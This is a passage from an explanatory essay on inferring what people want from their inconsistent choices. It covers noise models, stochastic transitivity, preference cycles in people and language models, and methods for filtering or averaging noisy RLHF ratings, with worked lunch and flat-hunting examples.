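# Inconsistent human choices in value inference: noise, or evidence about what people want

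## Three ways to read inconsistent choices

Value inference means working out what a person wants from what the person does. Economists have practised it since the 1930s under the name "revealed preference". For example, a shopper who takes apples when pears cost the same has given some evidence of liking apples better. Computer scientists took up the problem around 2000 because they wanted machines to act on people's wishes and had found those wishes hard to write down as instructions. The inference would be easy for both groups if people chose consistently, but often they don't. The same person picks the salad on Monday and the fries on Tuesday, or pays for a gym and stays at home. A system that learns from such a record can look for a cause of the conflict, blend all the choices into one score, or dismiss the odd ones as noise. The values it attributes to the person depend a good deal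 on which of these it does.

### Choices as evidence of wants

A reward function assigns each outcome a number that represents how much the person wants it. Economists usually call this a utility function. A policy is a full description of what the person does in every situation. The planner is the process, errors included, that turns the person's reward function into a policy. For example, a traveller wants to get to the airport cheaply but takes a taxi because she wrongly believes that the buses have stopped for the night. Her wish for a cheap trip is part of her reward function, and her false belief is part of her planner. An onlooker who sees only the taxi and forgets about the planner will conclude that she likes taxis.

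In ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a programmer writes down a reward function and the machine finds by trial and error a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Writing the function is simple for chess, where a win earns one point, a loss minus one and a draw nothing. Nobody knows quite what to write down for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function from examples of people's behaviour. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey how economists and computer scientists handle this problem. The largest published real-world use they know of is in Google Maps, where engineers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

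A machine could copy what people do with no theory of what they want. The usual reason for going further comes from *What is ambitious value learning?* (Shah, 2018), which argues that a copy can at best match the human, while a system that had the person's utility function could pursue it more capably than the person does. In the discussion under the essay, Shah adds that such a system needs a good model of the mistakes people make. It therefore has to interpret a person's contradictions, whereas an imitator can simply reproduce them at the rate they occur.

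The inference itself often runs on Bayes' rule, which Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, apply to exactly this problem. The analyst starts with a prior, which is a probability for each candidate reward function before any choices come in. For each candidate the analyst then works out the likelihood, meaning how probable the observed choices would be if that candidate were true and the planner worked as assumed. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that everything sums to one, gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate after the evidence:

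P(reward | choices) ∝ P(choices | reward, planner) × P(reward)

Suppose a host thinks a guest is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee, and assumes that people take their preferred drink four times out of five. If the guest takes tea, the host's probability that she prefers tea rises from 50% to 80%. If she takes coffee the next time, it falls back to 50%. If the host had started at 10% for tea, because nearly everybody in the building drinks coffee, the first cup of tea would have raised the probability to only 31%.

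The calculation depends on the "four times out of five", which is a claim about the planner. If it were "always", the calculation would fail once the guest had drunk one cup of each, because a person who always takes her favourite could not have done that under either hypothesis. So anyone who infers values from conflicting choices has to allow for some error, or for some change in what the person wants. People disagree about which kind of error or change to allow for, and how much.

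### How choices come to conflict

*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) gives the two textbook conditions for a consistent preference. The first is that the person never ranks x above y and also y above x. The second is that if x is not better than z, and z is not better than y, then x is not better than y. When the set of options is finite, these conditions hold exactly when each option can be given a number so that the preferred option always has the higher number. A person's choices are inconsistent when no single fixed ranking of the options can produce them without error, which can happen in several ways.

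The simplest kind of inconsistency is giving different answers to the same question. Someone choosing which of two holiday photographs to frame picks the beach on Sunday and the mountain on Wednesday. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten people compared pairs of AI responses, then compared the same pairs three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If they had a settled preference for each pair and a fixed chance of choosing against it, this rate would mean they did so one time in five (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). That figure is rough because there were only ten participants, and they may not have had settled preferences. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) say they think people often don't. They cite Philip Converse's 1964 study, in which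 people's answers to some political questions changed so much between interviews that many of them seem to have had no opinion on those questions to measure.

Cycles need at least three options. A flat-hunter takes the first flat over the second because it is bigger, the second over the third because it is cheaper, and the third over the first because it is nearer to work. Each choice makes sense by itself, but no ranking of the flats fits all three, so an analyst who assumes a single ranking has to treat at least one choice as an error. Benavoli and Azzimonti name several possible sources of departures from a single ranking: noise in the person's judgement, options too similar for her to tell apart, and several conflicting utilities. The flat-hunter looks like the last of these, since size, price and distance each decide one of her choices, and an analyst who put those choices down to carelessness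 would miss that.

Choices also depend on the setting and on the wording of the question. A patient agrees to an operation when the surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate but hesitates at a 10% mortality rate, though the two figures mean the same thing. Psychologists have studied a related case since 1971. An experimenter offers a choice between a bet with a good chance of a moderate prize and a bet with a small chance of a large one. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one when asked what each is worth to them. One school of psychologists takes this as a sign that people don't have stable preferences and instead form them when asked.

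That conclusion may be too quick. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that choosing and pricing can be noisy to different degrees. If everyone in a group prefers the safer bet, but they choose it 90% of the time and price it higher only 60% of the time because pricing is harder, the two methods disagree by 30 points even though preferences are stable. When O'Donoghue and colleagues allowed for this, and for differences between people, they could statistically rule out stable preferences in only 20% of 323 older experiments and 12% of 424 newer ones, even under their strictest assumptions. The newer experiments, though, had recorded choices and prices from the same people. When the economists linked each person's choice to that person's own price, and assumed normally distributed preferences and noise, they rejected stability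 in roughly 80% of 84 groupings of the data. Choosing made people look more cautious than pricing in about half of the groupings and less cautious in the other half. As they acknowledge, a rejection could also mean that the normality assumption was wrong. Still, the same data looked like noise in the totals and mostly stopped looking like noise at the level of the individual, so totals alone can hide evidence against stable preferences.

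The fourth kind is reversal over time. Evans and colleagues describe a person who prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day arrives, she switches and takes the $100. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, found a similar reversal with snacks. They asked 200 employees in Amsterdam to choose between fruit and junk food for delivery in a week, then let them choose again on the day. Of those who had first asked for fruit, between 62% and 82%, depending on the group, switched to junk food. Between 0% and 8% switched the other way.

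Read and van Leeuwen give a calculation that shows how a reversal like this can arise without randomness. Suppose fruit is worth 25 on the day it is eaten and 200 later, while junk food is worth 100 on the day and 100 later. The person gives full weight to today and half weight to everything after today. If she chooses just before eating, the fruit comes to 25 + 100 = 125 and the junk food to 100 + 50 = 150, so she takes the junk food. If she chooses in advance, both days lie in the future and get half weight, so the fruit comes to 112.5 and the junk food to 100, and she takes the fruit. Her choice changes because the relative weight of the two days changes, even though she values the snacks the same way on both occasions.

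Last, people's words and actions conflict. Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit, and regrets each cigarette. A model that only predicts her behaviour will be very accurate if it predicts that she smokes, but it may fail to identify what she values. Unlike in the other conflicts, her behaviour alone may be perfectly regular. The inconsistency appears only when an analyst also counts what she says as evidence.

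### Discarding, averaging and fitting

In an invented example, a woman buys lunch at work 100 times, choosing the soup 70 times and the burger 30 times. No fixed ranking of the two dishes produces that record without error, since a fixed ranking predicts that she would choose the same dish all 100 times.

Discarding means keeping the dominant pattern and treating the choices against it as uninformative. An analyst who discards the 30 burger choices concludes that she prefers soup, and would conclude the same if she had chosen soup 51 times or 99. The result is a ranking that doesn't show how much she prefers soup to burgers.

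Researchers routinely discard inconsistent judgements, often with good reason. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked people how strongly they preferred one response to another, and tested its models only on the "much better" judgements because participants were unreliable when they called a response only "slightly better". A coarser filter removes inconsistent people altogether. This matters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on a reward learned from people's comparisons of its outputs. In two collections of human ratings of AI responses, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved the mean rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Whether the new verdicts are closer to what people value depends on whether the removed raters were answering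 at random or had real views that shifted with the context, and a filter on inconsistency alone does not distinguish the two.

Averaging means giving every choice weight and combining them all into one scale of value. For choices between two options the standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the logarithm of the odds of choosing soup equals soup's advantage in reward multiplied by a rationality parameter, beta, that says how reliably the person picks the better option. With beta set to 1, the advantage of soup is

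ln(70/30) = 0.85.

This reading uses how often she chose a burger to measure how strongly she prefers soup. With 51 soups the advantage would have been 0.04, and with 99 it would have been 4.60. Her preference can then be weighed against other things she cares about. If a long queue for the soup reduces its value to her by 1 on the same scale, then on an average day the soup is not worth the queue. Discarding the burger choices leaves only a ranking, which can't be used for this comparison because it doesn't show how much she prefers soup.

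But the 0.85 depends on the assumption that all 100 lunches tested the same preference under the same conditions. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that averaging is often right. Someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak, measurable preference, and the researchers think training on it is defensible if the variation comes from legitimate considerations that weigh differently in different contexts. They identify two situations where the same 75% would be misleading: the person has no preference at all, or the variation follows something that ought not to matter, such as the order of the options.

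Now suppose the cafeteria recorded how she ordered. On some days she ordered from her desk in the morning, and on others she ordered at the counter at lunchtime.

| Where she ordered | Soup | Burger | Share of soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| From her desk, in the morning | 57 | 3 | 95% |
| At the counter, at lunchtime | 13 | 27 | 32.5% |
| All orders | 70 | 30 | 70% |

Fitting means explaining the inconsistency by a further variable, and here the variable is the setting. To see how much it explains, one can compare log-likelihoods. A log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a model had given to each thing that happened, and values closer to zero are better. A model with a constant 70% chance of soup scores

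70 ln 0.70 + 30 ln 0.30 = −61.1.

A model with one probability for the morning and another for the counter scores

57 ln 0.95 + 3 ln 0.05 + 13 ln 0.325 + 27 ln 0.675 = −37.1.

The difference of 24 means the actual record is about 25 billion times more probable under the second model. That model has one more adjustable number, which always improves the fit a little, but a common penalty for this (half the logarithm of the number of observations) reduces the difference by only 2.3.

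A constant noise rate therefore describes this woman's choices poorly. It predicts 42 soups in the morning and 28 at the counter, but she had 57 and 13. An analyst who discarded her 30 burgers as random slips would have missed that she chose 27 of them at the counter. Assuming a constant rate is still a common convenience. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes earlier methods that fit a single global beta to people's responses.

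Fitting also leaves some noise. Three burgers in the morning and 13 soups at the counter still go against the pattern of their setting, so 16 of the 100 choices remain unexplained, down from 30. Another variable, such as the weather, might explain some of those. But with enough variables an analyst can explain any record completely, even a random one, so a better fit counts as evidence only when it is much better, as it is here.

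### What the better fit leaves open

The setting predicts what she orders, but this doesn't establish what she wants. A model can include the setting as part of either her values or her planner, and there are at least three ways to read her lunches.

She may want different things in the two settings. Soup has an advantage of ln(57/3) = 2.94 in the morning, and the burger has an advantage of ln(27/13) = 0.73 at the counter. On this reading, she wants a burger when she stands in front of the grill on a cold day, so there is no mistake to correct.

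Alternatively, she may want soup throughout, with the same advantage of 2.94 as in her morning orders, but lapse at the counter. On about two visits in three, the smell of the grill leads her to order something else before she considers her preference. A lapse rate of 65.8% gives 0.95 × 0.342 = 0.325, which is the observed share of soup at the counter.

The remaining possibility is that she misjudges her hunger in the morning. When she orders at half past nine, after breakfast, she expects to want something light for lunch, but at one o'clock she doesn't. On this reading, she wants the burger at lunchtime, with its advantage of 0.73, and the soup orders she placed from her desk are the errors.

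All three readings give soup a probability of 0.95 in the morning and 0.325 at the counter, so all three score −37.1. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior of each by the same likelihood, so their relative probabilities don't change. An analyst who began with a probability of one third for each still has one third for each after 100 lunches, and would after 100,000. But the right lunch to bring her depends on which reading is correct. Someone fetching her food at one o'clock should bring soup if she lapses at the counter, and the burger if she misjudges her hunger in the morning. If her wants differ with the setting, the right choice depends on where she would have been ordering.

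Assumptions about how people plan can even lead a model to infer that someone prefers the option they chose less often. Evans and colleagues gave their program data on a simulated diner who ate at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. On the café trip, the diner took a longer route that avoided passing a donut shop. Their model allowed for temptation and assigned a probability of 0.59 to the diner preferring the café. A model without temptation inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the café visit as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought the diner preferred the café. With a margin of 7 points either way, that isn't a clear majority, but it suggests that people don't simply count visits.

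Real lunch orders show a similar effect to the lunch example, but a much smaller one. In *Advance Ordering for Healthier Eating?* (VanEpps, Downs and Loewenstein, 2016), 195 students ordered a free lunch either before a class or right after it. Those who ordered before class chose 890 calories on average, compared with 999 for those who ordered after. An earlier experiment with office workers, many of whom ordered under both conditions, found a difference of about 30 calories that was only marginally significant. Of 261 office workers asked, 87% thought they ordered the same way regardless of the time.

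VanEpps and colleagues draw on theories that resemble the readings above: people overweight immediate pleasure, people who have just eaten underestimate how hungry they will be, or people have a "want" self and a "should" self that prevail at different times. They also measured hunger and satisfaction, which a list of orders doesn't show. Students who ordered before class reported less hunger, 3.46 against 4.89 on a seven-point scale, but hunger did not significantly account for the difference in calories. Students who ordered in advance were also not significantly less satisfied with their lunch. These results give little support to the idea that people in the morning misjudge what they will want, but the samples are too small to rule it out.

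The snack experiment tests the same idea more directly. Read and van Leeuwen asked some employees right after lunch to choose a snack, which they would receive right after lunch a week later. These people could therefore judge their future appetite by their present one. In advance, 74% of them asked for fruit. On the day, 62% of those switched to junk food, leaving about 30% of the group taking fruit. Misjudged hunger can't explain that switch, though it does have some effect. Among people due to receive their snack after lunch, those who chose while hungry asked for junk food more often than those who chose while full (44% against 26%). To explain the rest, Read and van Leeuwen compare their participants to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette: they know what they crave, and are willing to impose on their later selves a discipline that they won't impose on themselves now.

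That still leaves an analyst to choose between the other two readings. The employee who wanted fruit last week and takes crisps today has either lapsed or changed her mind. Comparing her to smokers makes it sound like a lapse, mainly because most people already believe that smokers would be better off quitting. An analyst has to bring in a belief like that from outside the choices. In the discussion under his essay, Shah considers treating anything a person does as possibly mistaken except what she says about how she wants her life to go. He thinks this is better than most models of human error but may still be wrong, since people can be mistaken about that too. For the woman with the soup and the burgers, an analyst could ask her, see how she feels at three in the afternoon, or decide in advance that her morning choices are wiser than her lunchtime ones. Each of these adds something that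 her orders don't contain, and each could mislead.

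## What it means to call a choice noise

An analyst who calls the 30 burger lunches noise is claiming that the woman's departures from the best choice are random, and that they carry no information about what she wants beyond how often they happen or how large they are. The analyst can claim this without deciding whether she lapsed at the counter or changed her mind. Researchers make the claim exact in several ways, which lead to different conclusions about what a 70/30 split shows.

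### Three models of random error

In the tremble model, the person picks at random with probability ε (epsilon) and otherwise takes the option she prefers. With two options, half of the random picks land on the preferred one anyway, so she chooses it with probability

P = 1 − ε/2.

A 70% share for soup gives ε = 0.6. On this account, she ordered at random on about 60 of the 100 days, getting soup on 30 of them by luck, and chose soup deliberately on the other 40. Her record would be the same under this account whether she loved soup or only just preferred it.

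The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a different account in 1927. Each time the person considers an option, she perceives its reward plus a random error, and she takes whichever option looks better at that moment. She orders soup when

R(soup) + e₁ > R(burger) + e₂.

If the two errors are independent and follow the same normal bell curve with standard deviation s, the probability of soup is

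P = Φ( (R(soup) − R(burger)) / (s√2) ),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. A 70% share now means that soup is ahead by 0.74 s. Errors often reverse a close call and rarely reverse an easy one, so the frequency of her choices measures how strongly she prefers soup.

Economists call models of this kind random utility models. Benavoli and Azzimonti point out that the shape of the error is an assumption. If it follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve that statisticians also use for extremes such as yearly flood peaks, the result is the Boltzmann model:

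P(option) = exp(β R(option)) / (sum of exp(β R) over all the options on offer).

For two options this is the Bradley-Terry model, which put soup ahead by 0.85 when β was 1.

A single pair of dishes can't show which model is right, since each of them can reproduce any split between 50% and 100%. Three dishes can. Suppose she takes soup over a burger 70% of the time, and a burger over salad 70% of the time. The models differ about soup against salad:

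| Model | What one 70/30 split gives | Predicted share of soup over salad |
|---|---|---|
| Tremble | ε = 0.6, no strength of preference | 70% |
| Thurstone | A lead of 0.74 s | 85.3% |
| Boltzmann | A lead of 0.85/β | 84.5% |

A person choosing lunch sometimes picks an option she values less. In the tremble model, she makes this mistake equally often whatever the options are. In Thurstone's model and the Boltzmann model, she makes it less often when the options differ more in value. Those two models are so similar here that an analyst would need to observe thousands of lunch choices to tell them apart, and most people choose between them for convenience.

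An analyst can also combine the two kinds of error. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, do this because language models often refuse to choose between hard options and may state that they are picking at random. In their formula a random pick happens with probability ε, and otherwise the Bradley-Terry model applies:

P = ε/2 + (1 − ε) × P(Bradley-Terry).

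With β at 1, a 70% share fits ε = 0 with a lead of 0.85 and ε = 0.3 with a lead of 1.30 equally well. As ε approaches 0.6, the lead needed to fit that share grows without limit. An analyst who attributes more of her burger choices to inattention must therefore infer that she prefers soup more strongly when she pays attention.

The Boltzmann model also predicts that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options stays the same whatever else is on the menu, which is often wrong. Suppose she chooses soup and burger in a ratio of 7 to 3, and the cafeteria adds a second soup that she likes just as much. The model then predicts a ratio of 7 to 7 to 3, so the burger falls from 30% of her choices to 18%. More likely, she would keep having a burger about three days in ten and divide the other days between the soups. The model gets this wrong because it treats the errors for the two similar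 soups as unrelated. Benavoli and Azzimonti mention an alternative, the multinomial probit model, in which the errors for different options can be correlated.

### Why beta and the scale of reward come as a pair

In the Boltzmann formula, β and reward occur only as a product. A lead of 0.85 with β = 1 gives a 70% chance of soup, and so does a lead of 8.5 with β = 0.1, or a lead of 0.085 with β = 10. We therefore can't tell from her choices whether the woman cares a lot about lunch and orders carelessly, or hardly cares and orders very precisely. Observing more lunches doesn't help, because both descriptions give each choice the same probability. Thurstone's model has the same problem, because its predictions depend only on the ratio of the lead to s.

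Choices can still reveal the ratios between differences in reward. If the log odds are 0.85 for soup over a burger and 1.70 for soup over salad, and she is equally reliable in both comparisons, then the difference in reward between soup and salad is twice that between soup and the burger, whatever β is. Analysts often set β to 1 and fold its effect into the reward numbers. This doesn't change one person's ranking, but it matters when they compare people, because a colleague who orders soup 90% of the time may want it more or may just make fewer mistakes.

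Money gives the scale a unit but doesn't fully solve the problem. If an experimenter offers someone various sums in place of a lottery ticket, she might nearly always refuse $10, nearly always accept $50, and be unpredictable in between. That range measures her inconsistency in dollars, but it could be wide because she chooses carelessly or because a few dollars matter little to her.

### What a single noisy ranking predicts

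All three models assume that the person has one fixed scale of value and that the size of the error doesn't depend on which options she compares. Together these assumptions produce a testable prediction called strong stochastic transitivity. If she chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then she must choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two shares:

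P(A over C) ≥ max[ P(A over B), P(B over C) ].

If she takes soup over a burger 70% of the time and a burger over salad 60% of the time, she has to take soup over salad at least 70% of the time. Thurstone's model and the Boltzmann model imply this because soup's lead over salad is the sum of its lead over the burger and the burger's lead over salad. The tremble model only just satisfies it, since all three shares are equal in that model. A milder condition, weak stochastic transitivity, requires only that she take soup over salad at least half the time.

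These are conditions on frequencies, so a single cycle doesn't violate them. Suppose someone has a fixed ranking of three flats, A, B and C, and picks the one she ranks higher in any pair with probability p. If she compares each pair once and her errors are independent, she can produce a cycle in two ways, with probabilities p²(1 − p) and p(1 − p)², which add up to p(1 − p). With p = 0.7 she produces a cycle 21% of the time, while someone who tosses a coin for every comparison produces one 25% of the time. One cycle is therefore weak evidence that a person has no ranking.

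The opposite mistake is to treat every violation of strong stochastic transitivity as proof that the person has more than one ranking. Suppose a renter always picks flat A over flat B, which is identical except that it costs €10 more a month. Flat C is across town and so different that she finds the comparison hard, choosing B over C 52% of the time and A over C 53%. Her ranking is A, B, C throughout. But strong stochastic transitivity requires her to choose A over C every time, because she always chooses A over B. The condition fails because some comparisons are easier than others. The violation rules out a single ranking combined with errors of a constant size.

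### Cycles in people and in language models

The best-known attempt to find real cycles in people's choices is Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky asked people to choose repeatedly between pairs of gambles from a series in which each gamble had a slightly better chance of winning than the one before it and a slightly smaller prize. He showed the chances as sectors of a wheel, so neighbouring gambles were hard to tell apart by their odds but easy to tell apart by their prizes. He expected people to choose the larger prize when they compared neighbours, but the better odds when they compared the two ends of the series, where the difference in odds was obvious. Together, these choices would form a cycle. Several participants did choose in this way over many repetitions, too regularly for Tversky to attribute it to slips around one ranking. However, he had selected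 participants who showed signs of the pattern in a preliminary session, so the experiment shows that such people exist but gives little evidence of how common they are.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober reconsidered this evidence in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) and objected that a cycle in someone's majority choices doesn't show that she ever held a cyclic preference. For example, suppose a person has three moods that occur equally often. She ranks the options A, B, C in the first, B, C, A in the second, and C, A, B in the third. She then prefers A to B in two of the three moods, B to C in two, and C to A in two. Her majority choices form a cycle and violate even weak stochastic transitivity, although her ranking is transitive at every moment.

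A mixture of orderly rankings still has to obey a looser condition, the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

The person with three moods is exactly at the limit, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. If each of the three majorities were 80%, the sum would be 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4, and no mixture of rankings could produce those majorities. Regenwetter and his colleagues applied such tests to Tversky's data and to data from many other studies, and found that much of the reported evidence of cycles was compatible with transitive preferences.

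This result supports the idea that a person has an orderly ranking whenever she chooses. People sometimes cite it as evidence that inconsistent choices are noise, but that would require her ranking to be the same each time, which the result doesn't show. If her ranking changes from one occasion to the next, the minority choices reflect what she wanted on those occasions.

Chawla and colleagues tested the stricter condition, strong stochastic transitivity, on seven language models with public weights rather than on people. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks had factual answers (which US city has more inhabitants, which isotope has the longer half-life) and two did not (which joke is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should kill). The researchers gave the models every pair repeatedly, in both orders and in four wordings, with random labels for the items.

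They then ranked the items by average share of wins and looked at every set of three. If A beat B 70% of the time and B beat C 60% of the time, but A beat C only 55% of the time, that last figure falls 15 percentage points short of the 70%. They averaged this shortfall over all the sets. Some shortfall will appear by chance, so they compared the average with simulated data from a single noisy ranking, without assuming a particular shape for the curve that turns differences in score into probabilities. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the real shortfall was too large for a single noisy ranking to explain. The shortfalls remained when they held the wording and order of presentation fixed. One model, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

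Chawla and colleagues think the models may contain several orderly rankings, and they propose a mixture of these rankings as the replacement. But the violations also appeared when the models compared city populations, where there is only one correct order. A model with incomplete knowledge might be sure about some pairs of cities and guess at others, which would violate strong stochastic transitivity in the same way as the choices between flats did. Chawla and colleagues also list multi-dimensional comparison and correlated noise as other possible sources of cycles.

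The result shouldn't be carried over to people. Chawla and colleagues favour the explanation that language models learn from text by millions of people with incompatible values, and then from the feedback of many raters. A single person is shaped by fewer people. But anyone with enough repeated choices from one person could run the same test before calling her inconsistencies noise.

### How far noise can go

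The case for noise is stronger than these results may suggest. All measurement is noisy, and people answer differently even when nothing relevant has changed. Noise is also a simple explanation, since it adds only one parameter to the model, and it can produce patterns that look systematic. O'Donoghue and colleagues show how this can happen in the best-known preference reversal, in which people look more cautious when they choose between bets than when they price them.

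In their model, each person has an amount y* that is worth exactly as much to her as a given lottery. When she chooses between the lottery and a sure sum y, she compares y with y* plus an error. When she prices the lottery, she reports y* plus another error. Her preference is stable if y* is the same in both tasks, even if the errors differ in size.

Suppose a woman values a lottery at $35, so she prefers it to a sure $30. If her errors when choosing are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $20, she takes the sure sum 40% of the time. If her errors when pricing have a standard deviation of $5, she prices the lottery below $30 only 16% of the time. She looks much more cautious when choosing than when pricing, although her preference is the same in both tasks. This happens because noise moves the share of each response towards one half, and her choices are noisier than her prices.

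Something like this could be happening in the real data. If preferences are stable, O'Donoghue and colleagues' estimates imply that choosing is a good deal noisier than pricing. In the newer of their two datasets, choices were roughly twice as variable as prices, and the sum on offer was below the average price in about 70% of observations. Under those conditions, noise alone would make choosers look too cautious most of the time, and they did look more cautious in 80% of the newer experiments.

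So the standard test, which checks whether the two shares are equal, relies on the errors being identical in both tasks. With less restrictive assumptions, far fewer experiments count against stable preferences:

| Assumptions | Rejected among 323 older experiments | Rejected among 424 newer experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Errors identical in both tasks | 56% | 56% |
| Errors symmetric and unrelated to preferences; preferences symmetric across people | 20% | 12% |
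| Errors symmetric and unrelated to preferences | 9% | 0.5% |
| Errors symmetric | 3% | 0% |

This table can be read as a defence of stable preferences or as a warning about how much inconsistency can be explained as noise. O'Donoghue and colleagues give an example that supports the warning. If errors only have to average zero, any pair of shares fits stable preferences. Suppose someone values a lottery at $10 and can choose either the lottery or $12. Four times out of five, she overvalues the lottery by $5 and takes it. One time in five, she undervalues it by $20 and takes the money. Her errors average zero and she prefers the $12, but she chooses the lottery 80% of the time. An analyst who allows errors like these can keep any theory of what she wants, so the noise hypothesis has content only when someone specifies what kind of errors people make.

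Noise is a weaker explanation for the data that link each person's choices to her own prices. One comparison looked at people who had priced a lottery at about the sum offered as the alternative, when that sum was below the average price. Such a person has probably underpriced the lottery by mistake, just as an unusually bad exam result is partly bad luck. If her preference is stable, she should choose the lottery more than half the time. In fact, people chose the safer option 55% of the time.

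The direction of the deviations also depended on the question. When people weighed a sure sum against a lottery, they tended to be more cautious in choosing than in pricing if the lottery had two possible outcomes, but the reverse if it had three. Random error with an average of zero doesn't change direction in this way. The prices people gave were not symmetric around their average, so the assumption of normal distributions may explain part of this result, but probably not all of it.

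### Deleting suspected errors

Developers who train AI systems on human ratings often remove the choices they take to be noise. They do this when training the reward model, the part of RLHF that learns to predict how people will rate a response. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such filter. It represents each response as a list of numbers, with similar lists for responses with similar meanings. It then pairs the ratings in the data with the reward model's predictions. The mismatch in a pairing is small if the responses are similar and the scores agree, and large otherwise. Ordinary methods of this kind pair everything, but this one pairs only a fixed fraction and leaves out the part with the largest mismatch, so a rating that clashes with the scores of similar responses has no influence on training.

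To test the filter, they flipped some of the training labels in three collections and left the test data unchanged. The filter reduced the average squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on the first collection, 0.120 to 0.107 on the second and 0.089 to 0.057 on the third. It worked best when the fraction of labels it kept was close to the true fraction of unflipped labels, so a developer needs a reasonable estimate of the error rate beforehand.

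The researchers knew which labels were wrong in this experiment because they had flipped them, but nobody knows this about real ratings. Pan and colleagues also ran an existing error-detection program on five public collections, and it flagged between 1.44% and 47.77% of the labels. The two highest figures, 38.97% and 47.77%, came from collections rated by people. If nearly half of the labels in a two-way judgement were wrong, they would be close to worthless, so the program is probably counting a good deal of disagreement between people, or between situations, as error.

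Pan and colleagues say their filter depends on correct labels agreeing with the labels of similar examples better than noisy labels do. They worry that adversaries could imitate the pattern of correct labels. Raters who honestly hold a minority preference are also a problem. If 30% of raters prefer short answers and the rest prefer long ones, the minority's ratings will conflict with the ratings of similar examples, and a filter that keeps 70% of the data may remove exactly the minority's ratings.

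In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) delete cycles instead. The judges are again language models, which compare responses in pairs to provide the reward for training another model. With four responses to compare, the judges produced at least one cycle in 5–9% of cases. Liu and colleagues treat these cycles as random measurement error. Their method ranks the responses, mainly by wins minus losses, and deletes every judgement that contradicts the ranking. Each response then gets a reward equal to its wins minus its losses among the remaining judgements.

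The reasoning is that a mistake about two responses of very different quality contradicts many other judgements. Suppose the judge wrongly prefers the worst of ten responses to the best. Each of the eight in between forms a cycle with that mistake if the judge correctly places it below the best and above the worst. If each judgement is right with probability p, this happens with probability p². A correct judgement ends up in a cycle only if the judge has made a mistake elsewhere. Liu and colleagues estimate that serious errors appear in about p/(1 − p) times as many cycles as correct judgements, or four times as many when p is 0.8. In their simulations, 85.2% of the deleted judgements were errors, compared with 20.1% of all judgements. The simulations assumed a true ranking and independent errors, so they show that the method works if the cycles are noise, but not whether they are.

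Deleting cycles raised scores only slightly. On a test of difficult requests, the model trained with cycle deletion scored 52.9, and a model whose rewards ignored the cycles scored 51.6. Scores varied by about one point between training runs. A method that kept every judgement and fitted a compromise score to all of them reached 52.5, so deletion did little better than a form of averaging. The number of cycles also depended on the judge's instructions. The judge produced cycles in 6.7% of cases under one prompt and in 2.3% under a more cautious prompt that led it to declare more ties. Some cycles may therefore come from pressing a judge to pick a winner when it has no clear preference.

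Liu and colleagues list four conditions for their argument: a judgement must be more likely right than wrong, there must be at least four responses and preferably eight, a true ranking must exist, and the cycles must come mainly from random error. They accept that the last two can fail. One response may be more accurate and another more creative, and a judge who weighs several qualities can produce a cycle for good reasons. In that case, they write, the method may remove valid preferences. The results of Chawla and colleagues make this a concern for language models, although the two groups studied different models and tasks.

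As an extension, Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether the same kind of cycle recurs. If a person's errors are independent, any of the three noise models produces a particular cycle among three options in at most 4/27 of attempts, or about 15%. A flat-hunter who chooses in that cycle once may have made a mistake. If she does so in six attempts out of ten, her choices are evidence of how she weighs size, price and distance, and deleting one of them would discard that evidence.

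## Averaging over occasions, settings and people

An analyst can keep all of the flat-hunter's choices, rather than delete some as mistakes, and look for the scores that fit them best overall. Averaging in this way implies that every choice is partly right, so each one moves the scores somewhat in its own direction.

### Scoring a cycle

Suppose the flat-hunter also rates how much more she likes one flat than another. She prefers A to B by 3 points, B to C by 2 and C to A by 1. No set of scores can reproduce these margins, because A would have to be 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 points better than itself.

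Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, propose choosing the scores whose differences come closest to the stated margins, as measured by the sum of the squared gaps. The method goes by the name of HodgeRank. When the person has compared every pair, each option's score is the sum of its margins, with losses counted as negative, divided by the number of options:

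A: (3 − 1) / 3 = 2/3

B: (2 − 3) / 3 = −1/3

C: (1 − 2) / 3 = −1/3

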